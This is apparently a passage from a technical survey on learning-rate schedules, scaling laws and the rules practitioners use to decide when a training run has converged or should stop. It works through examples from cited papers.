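For least-squares regression, the benefit of decay can be much larger than a logarithmic factor. Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, consider a model with many directions whose curvatures follow a power law. With a tuned learning rate, the excess loss shrinks as a power of the number of steps. Decaying the rate over any fixed share of the run, however short, gives a higher power than keeping it constant. A longer decay improves only the constant factor, and a linear decay over the whole run is best.

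### Training without a decay

Averaging the weights is another way to reduce the noise. In the quadratic example, the average of the last n positions has an expected excess loss of about σ²/(2Sn) when n is large, whatever the learning rate. With S = σ = 1, averaging 1,000 positions gives an expected excess loss of 0.0005, compared with 0.026 for a single position at η = 0.1. But if the weights are also moving along a river, the average lags behind the current weights.

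Schedule-free training combines averaging with a constant learning rate. It keeps a fast-moving set of weights z and their running average x, and computes each gradient at a mixture of the two:

y = (1 − β)z + βx

The gradient at y then updates z, and x can be used as the finished model at any point in the run. A typical β is 0.9, so the gradients are computed at a point close to the average.

Song, Baek and colleagues (*Through the River*, 2025) tested whether this keeps the model near the river. They trained a language model with 124 million weights, once with ordinary AdamW and once with a schedule-free version, both at constant learning rates. From various points in each run, they applied a short AdamW phase whose learning rate started low and decayed, so that the weights could sink to the river without moving far along it. The loss dropped sharply for the ordinary run but hardly changed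 for the schedule-free run.

With β at 0.95, the decay barely improved the loss, but at 0.1 and 0.5 it lowered the loss considerably, so the averaged weights in those runs must still have been well above the river. A schedule-free run with poor settings can therefore level off too early, and it has no late drop in loss to reveal the problem.

Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, adapted the method to larger models and batches. The comparison with a linear decay over the whole run depended on how long the models trained:

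| Tokens per weight | Largest model | Compared with a full linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 billion weights | Better for small models, slightly worse for large ones |
| 100 | 2 billion weights | Better except for the largest model |
| 1,000 | 1 billion weights | Better at every size |

At 1,000 tokens per weight, a 120-million-weight model trained with the method matched the final loss of a linear-decay run 45% longer. The method also beat WSD at every size at 20 and 100 tokens per weight. The version for the longest runs still changes during training, gradually raising β and giving later weights more influence on the average. It also adjusts its learning rate automatically, so these results do not isolate the effect of averaging.

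### Finding a better valley

In the river-valley model, the weights stay in one valley. A high learning rate could also help by letting them leave a poor local minimum. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) argues that this is why non-convexity matters for learning-rate decay. When the loss has several minima, SGD takes far longer to reach its long-run distribution at a small learning rate, even after allowing for the shorter steps.

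*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, November 2026) proves that decaying the learning rate can make SGD exponentially faster at getting within ε of the lowest loss, f*. The theorem covers losses with d weights that are sums of separate functions, each depending on only a few weights or a few combinations of them.

A fixed learning rate η that is small enough to keep the weights near a minimum can be too small for them to cross a barrier in a practical number of steps. With noise of variance 1 in each of d directions, the noise floor is about dη/4, so keeping it down to ε requires η of the order of ε/d. But the expected time to cross a barrier of height E grows exponentially with E/η, and is about e^(2E/η) steps in a simple approximation. With d = 100 and ε = 1, η has to be about 0.04, and crossing a barrier of height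 1 takes about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, steps. At η = 0.4 the crossing takes only about 150 steps, but the noise floor is ten times too high.

Lowering the learning rate gradually avoids this conflict. Suppose each weight can sit in one of two wells, one deeper than the other. At a high learning rate, every weight crosses between them often and spends more time in the deeper one. As the rate falls, each weight spends a larger share of its time in the deeper well but crosses less often. If the rate falls slowly enough, most weights are in the deeper well by the time they can no longer cross.

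Ozgul and colleagues prove that training with a suitable learning-rate decay reaches the target with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. For some losses of this kind, training with any fixed learning rate of order ε/d or smaller takes a number of steps exponential in d.

The proof for decay does not apply to neural networks. It assumes separable losses, Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere, and a technical condition that connects SGD to a continuous-time process. A network's weights interact across layers, and its gradient noise changes during training. The comparison also leaves out larger fixed rates, which could pass through the target region without staying there. The theorem shows that decay can lead to a better minimum, but there is no evidence yet that this causes the late drop in language-model training.

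### Why the gradient can grow as the loss falls

In the valley example, a lower learning rate reduces both the loss and the gradient. The typical gradient norm is 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. In large networks, the gradient norm can instead rise while the loss drops at the end of the run. Defazio traced this rise to an interaction between normalization, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule.

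Let w be the weights of one layer that is followed by normalization, g their batch gradient and λ the strength of the weight decay. Plain SGD makes the update w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg. Because g is perpendicular to w, the squared length after the step is

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Weight decay shortens the vector and the gradient step lengthens it. The two effects balance when (2ηλ − η²λ²)‖w‖² = η²‖g‖². The term with η²λ² is negligible in practice, which leaves

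‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

With λ = 0.0001, the predicted ratio is 0.045 at η = 0.1 and 0.45 at η = 0.001. The ratio depends only on the settings, so it does not show how close the weights are to a stationary point.

The increase comes partly from shorter weights and partly from the larger gradients they produce. If nothing else changes, cutting η by a factor of 100 makes the weights about 3.2 times shorter and the gradient 3.2 times longer.

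Defazio tested the prediction on ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 100 epochs of ImageNet. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the ratios in the normalized layers started far apart but soon reached the predicted value and stayed there. With a cosine schedule, they followed the predicted value as it changed for most of the run but fell behind it near the end, although they were still rising quickly.

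The weights fall behind because they take about 1/(4ηλ) steps to reach the balance. Without momentum and with λ = 0.0001, that is 25,000 steps at η = 0.1 but 2.5 million at η = 0.001, five times the length of the whole run. With momentum, η in these formulas becomes η/(1 − β), which shortens the delay tenfold for β = 0.9. With or without momentum, a brief decay to zero ends before the weights can reach the new balance.

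The language-model test used a network of 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens of educational web text with AdamW and a cosine schedule. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. A run of 10 billion tokens, a common length for comparing training methods, was too short to show the increase.

Defazio's correction, AdamC, multiplies the weight decay of normalized layers by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. The predicted ratio then becomes √(2λ/η_max), which doesn't depend on the current learning rate. In the 200-billion-token run, AdamC removed most of the rise in the gradient norm and kept the length of the weights much more stable. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW after Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each.

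The lower loss may come from a more effective learning-rate decay. When a layer's weight vector is shorter, a step of a given length changes its direction more, and only the direction affects the output. For SGD, the speed at which the direction changes is proportional to η/‖w‖². At equilibrium with ordinary weight decay, making the learning rate 100 times smaller reduces this speed only by a factor of 10, because the weight vector also becomes shorter. With the correction, its length stays the same and the speed falls by a factor of 100.

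The argument is less exact for AdamW than for SGD. It leaves out momentum and assumes that Adam's running average of squared gradients is steady. Transformers also do not have a normalization layer directly after every set of weights, so Defazio applied the correction to all linear layers except the last. The correction still works, which is good evidence that the mechanism causes most of the late rise in this model, but the test covers only one small language model.

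The gradient norm can also rise without a learning-rate schedule. Schedule-free training averages weight vectors, and the average of several vectors of equal length is shorter than the vectors themselves. Shorter weights mean larger gradients. On the 120-million-weight model, Defazio found that the gradient norm more than doubled over a schedule-free run with a weight decay of 0.05. It changed by about 25% with ordinary AdamW and a linear learning-rate decay, and hardly at all with AdamC.

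Training can also become unstable as the weights shrink, because the curvature of the loss grows. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that the loss can spike once the length of scale-invariant weights falls below √(ηρ/2), where η is the learning rate and ρ is the curvature along the gradient at length 1. In small networks with normalization, spikes coincided with periods when the weights stayed below this length. Small networks without normalization had no spikes. In a transformer with 187 million weights, spikes were more frequent with stronger weight decay.

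The equilibrium does not account for all growth in the gradient norm. On ImageNet, Defazio applied the same correction to SGD and averaged five runs. The sharp rise at the end disappeared, but the norm still climbed slowly and steadily throughout training. Defazio does not explain this drift.

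## When large language-model runs stop

Developers of large language models usually decide before a run begins when it will end. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, note that developers often know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Developers then choose a model size and a number of tokens that use the whole budget, and set the learning rate to finish its decay at the last token. This plan includes no test of the gradient, and the loss is usually still falling when the run ends.

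### The economics of stopping early

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained why stopping early can save compute. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss after S steps roughly followed

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

where N is the number of weights and S counts steps with very large batches. The first term is the asymptotic loss of a model of that size. The second is what further training could still remove.

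At a fixed compute budget, a model with 1% more weights must train for about 1% fewer steps. The first term then falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%. These changes cancel when the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the first. Reaching a given loss therefore takes the least compute when the model is large enough to get there while still 10% above its own asymptotic loss.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this with stopping at 2%, their estimate of what researchers usually did at the time. Let N and S describe the model that stops at 10%, and N′ and S′ the one that stops at 2%. Both must end at the same loss, which is 1.10 times the first model's asymptotic loss and 1.02 times the second's. This gives

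N/N′ = (1.10/1.02)^(1/0.077) ≈ 2.7

The part of the loss that training could still remove is 0.10/1.10, or 1/11, of the final loss for the first model and 0.02/1.02, or 1/51, for the second. It shrinks as S^(−0.76), so

S/S′ = (11/51)^(1/0.76) ≈ 0.13

The best batch size depends only on the loss, so it is the same for both models, and the ratio of their compute is 2.7 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35. The larger model has 2.7 times as many weights but needs 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. (Without rounding to 0.13 on the way, the updates differ by a factor of 7.5.)

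For example, the formula gives an asymptotic loss of 2.35 for a model with a billion weights. The model's loss comes within 2% of this, at 2.39, after about 117,500 steps. A model with 2.7 billion weights reaches 2.39 after about 15,600 steps.

A 2% margin is also hard to verify. Kaplan and colleagues found that the final loss varied by about 0.05 between otherwise similar runs, which is as large as the margin in this example. Their formula also predicts that the loss falls toward zero as weights and steps increase, which is impossible for text that is not fully predictable. They saw no sign that their models were approaching the true minimum.

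### How to divide the budget

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.5 times as many weights but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both numbers should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

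where D is the number of training tokens and E is the asymptotic loss for unlimited size and data. The last term is there because training stops before convergence. At the best division of a fixed budget, α times the second term equals β times the third. Since α and β are similar, a compute-optimal model loses about as much from its limited size as from its limited training.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that training to the lowest possible loss wastes compute, but disagreed about how early to stop.

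Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly on learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues had used one cosine schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, and taken the loss at intermediate points as the loss of shorter runs. This made short runs look worse than they were. After 10 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been at the end of a 10-billion-token schedule.

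In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 runs. They first reproduced the earlier result, then corrected one possible cause at a time. The table shows the exponent a, where the best model size grows as compute to the power a. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.5.

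| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| No decay, but optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Matching the decay to the length of the run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last setup agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues without any decay. The decay lowered the loss substantially but hardly changed which model size was best. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also reports that a fixed learning rate gives nearly the same exponents as separate cosine schedules. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw data from 2020 are not public, so the original runs cannot be checked directly.

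### Training past the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal rule counts only the compute used in training. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a smaller model needs less compute throughout its use. Developers now routinely train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, cite Llama-2-7B, which was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 times the recommended ratio. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, or 94 times the ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

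A rough calculation shows when this pays off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.02. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 34 billion weights and 640 billion tokens, using 5.5 times less training compute. But the smaller model uses about 52 billion fewer operations on every token it processes, so it makes up for its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A popular model can process that many. The formula comes from runs of at most 500 billion tokens on different data, so these numbers show only the rough size of the trade-off.

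By the same formula, the 8-billion-weight model ends 1.6% above its own asymptotic loss. With overtraining, small models are again trained to within about 2% of that limit, which Kaplan and colleagues considered wasteful. Halving the remaining gap would take 6.7 times as many tokens, or 100 trillion.

### Records of open runs

Developers of closed models seldom disclose how training went, so detailed records come mostly from much smaller open models. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) published every training batch and intermediate version of a language model so that others can check each step. *NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes a family of Romanian models, including assistants and embedding models, which map texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) documents VectraYX-600M, a Spanish-language security model.

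| Run | Weights | Training data | Schedule | Reason for stopping | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion tokens | Cosine to 10% of the peak rate | Token budget reached | Held-out loss still falling |
| Neurograf base models | 160 million to 6 billion | 131 billion tokens each | Warmup-stable-decay to 5% of the peak rate | Same token budget for every size | Held-out loss still falling |
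| Neurograf assistants | 1.5, 3.2 and 6 billion | 88.5 million tokens each | Fixed run of 5,333 steps | About two passes, to limit repetition | Training loss still falling |
| Neurograf embedding models | 160 and 560 million | 4.8 million text pairs each | Fixed run of 100,000 steps | Planned steps completed | Accuracy flat, loss still falling |
| VectraYX-600M | 662 million | 10 of 15.7 billion planned tokens | Cosine, unfinished | Halted at 64% and never resumed | Learning rate still elevated |

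OPEN-1B trained on about 250 tokens per weight, 12 times the compute-optimal ratio. Its held-out loss was 2.60 after 300 billion tokens, 2.59 after 350 billion and 2.58 at the end. Its training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens and 2.60 at the end, because the mix of texts in the batches varied. Anyone watching only the training loss could have judged the run converged at 150 billion tokens, although the held-out loss fell by another 0.07 after that.

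The five Neurograf base models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so the smallest had 791 tokens per weight and the largest 22. Using the same data makes it possible to compare sizes, but training stops regardless of how close each model is to its own limit.

Rotaru says that no convergence criterion determined when to stop fine-tuning the assistants. More training might have lowered the loss or led to memorization, and Rotaru did not test which. The stopping point also affected the comparison between models, because on identical batches the 6-billion-weight model's lead over the smallest assistant grew from about 0.15 near step 500 to 0.21 near the end.

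The embedding models kept training on a fixed plan after their main score had stopped improving. They had to pick the matching text from 48 candidates, and by step 60,000 their score was close to the maximum. Rotaru concludes that the remaining compute would have been better used on a harder task.

The VectraYX-600M run is the only one in the table that did not end as planned. Santillana trained the model on a single GPU in a cloud account that no longer exists. Because the learning rate never finished decaying, the same recipe could probably have reached a lower loss.

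### When the text runs out

Some runs have more compute than text and must repeat their data. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, describe an earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues for the value of repetition. If a model sees U unique tokens once and then repeats them R times, the data are worth

U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7 passes of new text and 40 passes would be worth 14.9. No number of passes could be worth more than 16.

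Ni and colleagues point out that the held-out loss never rises under this formula, although in practice it does once the model overfits. They measured the turning point in 21,345 runs of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The best number of passes over the data scaled roughly as U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the amount of unique text and N is the size of the model. Doubling U raises the best number of passes by about 30%, and doubling N lowers it by about a third.

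For a model with 10 billion weights and a trillion unique tokens, the fit gives a turning point of about 1,100 passes. This number is an extrapolation, since it would mean training on about a quadrillion tokens in total. It also does not apply to ordinary language models, because diffusion training masks different words on each pass, which makes repeated text more useful.

For ordinary language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the earliest step at which overfitting should end a run:

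S ≥ 2,100/g^(1/0.76)

where g is how much higher the final held-out loss is than it would be with unlimited data. If g is 0.1, the best stopping point is at step 43,000 or later. It is a lower bound because the held-out loss falls more slowly when data are limited. In such a run, unlike one that ends with its token budget, a rising held-out loss is a direct reason to stop.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

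A lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better final model, because developers usually train the pretrained model further on narrower tasks. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved during pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

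These versions came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on different amounts of text, lowering the learning rate to zero over the course of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

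A quadratic approximation shows how a model pretrained for longer can end up with a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning, even if its loss was lower before. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature S, it adds about ½Sδ² to the pretraining loss. Suppose longer pretraining lowers the loss from 2.60 to 2.58 but raises S from 1 to 1.5. With δ² = 0.1, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is 2.650 for the shorter run and 2.655 for the longer one.

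*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes catastrophic overtraining to an increase in sharpness caused by learning-rate decay during pretraining. The decay that produces the final drop in loss may therefore also make the model easier to damage later. Experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) support this explanation. In models with 60 million weights, both a higher peak learning rate and a training method that seeks flatter regions lowered the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning.

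*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a billion-weight model, pretrained with different learning rates and weight decays and then each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay gave better results at every learning rate, and the version with the best pretraining performance was not always the best after fine-tuning.

It is unclear how often this limits large models. Springer and colleagues found no decline in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models may not have trained for long enough to show one. Their training used at most about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500.

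### Saturation in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of problems solved. It cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually level off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers fitted the pass rate with an S-shaped curve,

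R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the asymptote. Half of the total gain comes by C_mid, and B sets the steepness. They found this fit more stable than a power law.

Suppose R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The model then reaches 90% of its total gain after 90,000 GPU-hours but needs 990,000 to reach 99%. The curve can also be flat early in a run, when most of the gain is still to come. Doubling the compute from 100 to 200 GPU-hours adds 0.004 to the pass rate, the same as doubling it from 500,000 to a million.

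Many runs end long before the plateau. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted only the rising part of the curve, because the available compute was not enough to estimate A well and reaching the plateau in every run would have taken far more.

Early data cannot show whether the asymptote is high or low. If A were 0.5 and C_mid 5,000 in the example above, the pass rate after 1,000 hours would be 0.333 instead of 0.336, even though the two curves would eventually level off 0.2 apart.

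A straight line in the logarithm of compute can fit as well as the S-shaped curve, even though it has no asymptote. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an average R² above 0.99 for both over the fitted range of compute. Predictions were reliable up to about twice that compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The straight line must eventually fail, because it would take the pass rate above 100%. Since it still fits well over this range, accurate short-range predictions are no evidence that a run is near saturation.

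### How reliable is a fitted asymptotic loss?

The best-known estimate of an asymptotic loss was wrong partly because the fitting procedure had not converged. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, the loss for unlimited model size and data, at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and obtained 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

The original procedure minimized the average error over the training runs instead of the sum. Averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller, so the optimizer's stopping rule ended the fit too early. The optimizer also stopped too early when the researchers refitted random subsets of the data to estimate the uncertainty, so the results hardly moved from their starting values and the confidence intervals were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals so narrow would have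 required about 600,000 training runs.

The choice of fit affects how converged a model appears to be. Chinchilla stopped about 8% above the loss that a model of its size would reach with unlimited data according to the original fit, but only about 4% above it according to the new one. The original fit also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the new one gives about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

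Even a nearly perfect fit may be weak evidence about the asymptote. Rotaru fitted the final losses of the five Neurograf base models with a curve that levels off at 0.4366 bits per byte of text, and the R² was 0.999993. But the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only five points. Its limit also applies to ever larger models trained on the same 131 billion tokens, not to one model trained longer, and Rotaru warns against reading it as the true unpredictability of Romanian.

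For a single run, the asymptote may be impossible to determine. Donaghy and colleagues say so for OPEN-1B and fit its held-out loss with a plain power law instead. That law predicts a fall of 0.09 between 200 and 400 billion tokens, but the measured fall was 0.05. A curve with an asymptote fits better, but very different asymptotes fit almost equally well. With T in billions of tokens, the curves

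2.4 + 1.61/T^0.365 and 1.8 + 1.48/T^0.108

both match the eight held-out losses published for 50 to 400 billion tokens to within about 0.012. At 800 billion tokens, they would still differ by only 0.02. By the first curve, OPEN-1B ended about 8% above its asymptotic loss, and by the second, 43%.

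## The tests practitioners use to call a run converged

Researchers who cannot tell from a fitted curve how low the loss will eventually go need another rule for ending a run. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, note that researchers often report training "until convergence" without giving their criterion. Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar (2021), in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*, found the same in their field and warn that this practice can make comparisons between models unfair.

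### One loss curve under several rules

Suppose a model's held-out loss is 2 + t^(−1/2), where t is the number of steps in thousands. The loss is 3 after 1,000 steps and 2.1 after 100,000, and it approaches 2 without ever reaching it.

A common rule is to stop training when the loss has fallen by less than a set amount over a recent window, such as 0.01 in the last 10,000 steps. With checks every 1,000 steps, the first window that meets this rule starts at step 59,000, when the loss is still 0.13 above its asymptote, and the run stops at step 69,000. The loss takes 625,000 steps to come within 2% of the asymptote, nine times as long. The rule can stop a run too early because a slow decline can still add up to a large reduction in loss over many steps.

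A patience rule ends a run when the best result so far has not improved enough for a set number of evaluations. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *A JEPA Recipe for Tabular Foundation Models*, stopped when the best validation error had not improved by more than 0.002 for 80 consecutive evaluations, 250 steps apart. A programmer could implement this rule in two ways. If the program updates the best value only after a gain of more than 0.002, several small gains can together restart the count, and the example run stops shortly after step 300,000. If it updates the best value after every improvement, a single evaluation has to beat the best so far by more than 0.002 to restart the count. That last happens near step 16,000, so the run stops near step 36,000.

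Kocmi and colleagues track BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. They stop when BLEU has not improved by more than 0.5% of its best value within the last half of all evaluations, so the window grows with the run. Applied to the example loss, the rule ends the run near step 1,675,000.

| Rule | Step at which the run stops | Loss above the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| No single evaluation gains 0.002, patience of 80 | 36,000 | 0.17 |
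| Less than 0.01 gained in 10,000 steps | 69,000 | 0.12 |
| Fixed budget | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Less than 0.002 gained in 20,000 steps | Just over 300,000 | 0.06 |
| Within 2% of the asymptote | 625,000 | 0.04 |
| Less than 0.5% gained in the second half of the run | 1,675,000 | 0.02 |

The growing window works well here because the drop in loss over the second half of the run is always 0.41 times the drop still to come. A small drop over that half therefore means that little remains. If the loss fell as t^(−0.1) instead, the remaining drop would be 14 times the drop over the second half.

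The growing window can also take very long to end a run. Kocmi and colleagues report that translation models for languages with little training data can converge within 50,000 steps, while models for languages with plenty of data were still improving after a million steps and the window had not yet ended their runs.

### Patience and noisy evaluations

Real evaluations fluctuate, so one unusually low loss can end a run. Near step 59,000 on the example curve, an evaluation that is 0.01 too low sets a record that the underlying loss takes another 10,000 steps to reach. With a patience of 1,500 steps, training stops unless another evaluation happens to beat the record within that time.

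Ivgi and colleagues pretrained language models with between 12,000 and 85 million weights, and stopped each run when the evaluation loss had not decreased for 1,500 steps. The final losses of most models followed a power law in model size, but several runs stopped too early and ended above it. When the researchers increased the patience, the number of steps to wait for an improvement, the loss in those runs fell considerably further and reached the predicted value.

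For the largest model, BERT-Base, Ivgi and colleagues raised the patience to 7,500 steps. The loss repeatedly stalled for long stretches and then fell further. It still ended slightly above the prediction, and they suspect that even this run was too short.

Comparing a run with a power law this way requires models of several sizes, most of them trained for long enough. If every run stopped too early by a similar margin, the losses could still fit a power law closely.

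When researchers count patience in evaluations, the spacing of those evaluations also matters. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a run can stop during an ordinary fluctuation if evaluations are close together, or continue for an unreasonable time if they are far apart. Their rule is less sensitive to spacing because it sets patience as a share of all evaluations so far.

### Stopping before overfitting

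Validation-based early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data gets worse, even if the training loss is still falling. A run that stops for this reason has usually not converged in any of the senses defined at the start.

The simplest version of early stopping ends training at the first rise in validation error. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, shows why this is too crude with a run whose validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping shortly after an early minimum at epoch 45 took about seven times as long and lowered the error by 1.1%.

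Prechelt compared three families of rules:

- GL stops when the validation error is more than α percent above its lowest value so far.
- PQ divides that percentage by a measure of recent training progress and stops when the quotient exceeds α. The progress is 1,000 × (m/b − 1), where m is the mean training error over the last five epochs and b the lowest error among them.
- UP stops when the validation error has risen over s successive five-epoch periods.

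Prechelt divided by progress because a network whose training error is still falling quickly has a better chance of recovering from a rise in validation error. None of these rules is certain to end a run, so he also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs. The validation loss on the example curve never rises, so none of the three rules would end the run. If the training loss followed the same curve and an epoch took 1,000 steps, the limit on progress would end the run at epoch 290.

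The experiment used 12 real datasets with 214 to 7,200 examples, each split in three different ways, and 12 small network designs. Three runs of each combination made 1,296 runs. Prechelt recorded when each of 14 criteria would have stopped each run, and kept the weights with the lowest validation error up to that point. The table gives six of the criteria, with times and errors relative to GL with α = 2. The last column shows how often a criterion led to the lowest validation error obtained with any of the 14 in the same run.

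| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, s = 2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, α = 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, s = 4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL, α = 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ, α = 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, s = 8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Switching from the fastest criterion to the slow PQ rule lowered the test error by about 4% but took four times as long. Much of the extra time was wasted, because runs under the PQ rule lasted, on average, about three times as long as it took to reach the weights that were eventually kept. No family of criteria had a large advantage, and Prechelt recommends a fast criterion unless an improvement of a few percent is worth the extra time.

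Prechelt's networks were tiny and trained with full-batch gradients, and he expected similar results only for tasks of comparable size and difficulty. A language model that sees each text once usually does not overfit, so rules that stop training when the validation loss rises are of little use.

### A share of the fitted gain

Practitioners can also fit a curve to the whole run and find where it reaches a set share of its total gain. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* to compare how quickly two abilities develop. They continued pretraining eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on German medical text from a corpus of 9.5 billion tokens.

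At 18 points in each run, they tested the model on multiple-choice medical questions. They also had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether its free-text answers were better than those of the original model. To each set of scores they fitted

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

where x is the number of training tokens, y₀ the starting score, A the asymptote and τ the time scale. This curve reaches 90% of its gain at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ.

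The preference scores reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and the multiple-choice accuracy after 3.5 billion. Someone watching only the preference scores could therefore have stopped after about half the training that accuracy needed. Separate ratings by the same judge may explain the gap, since helpfulness, clarity and engagement reached their ceilings early, while factuality kept improving until the end of training. The mix of tokens in the answers, which Doll and colleagues measured without a judge, also settled early, after a median of 1.9 billion tokens.

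The difference in speed is uncertain. Doll and colleagues discarded fits with R² below 0.6, which left six models with usable fits for both preference and accuracy. Preference settled first in five of them (p = 0.06). For one model, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from 3.8 to 13.7 billion tokens, beyond the size of the corpus.

For a loss that follows a power law, the 90% point also grows with the length of the run. An exponential through the example curve at steps 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 levels off at 2.087 instead of 2, and reaches 90% of its gain at step 78,000. If the run is ten times as long and the three points are spaced in proportion, the 90% point moves to step 780,000. Doll and colleagues used the same checkpoints for both abilities, so the order in which the abilities settled is more informative than the token counts.

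Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined thresholds on recent change and remaining gain. They fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the validation accuracy of each finished run. If Δ is the range of the fitted curve, the convergence step is the first point at which both of these hold:

- The accuracy changes by at most 0.02Δ, or 0.005 if that is larger, over the next tenth of the run.
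- The best later accuracy is at most 0.1Δ higher, or 0.005 if that is larger.

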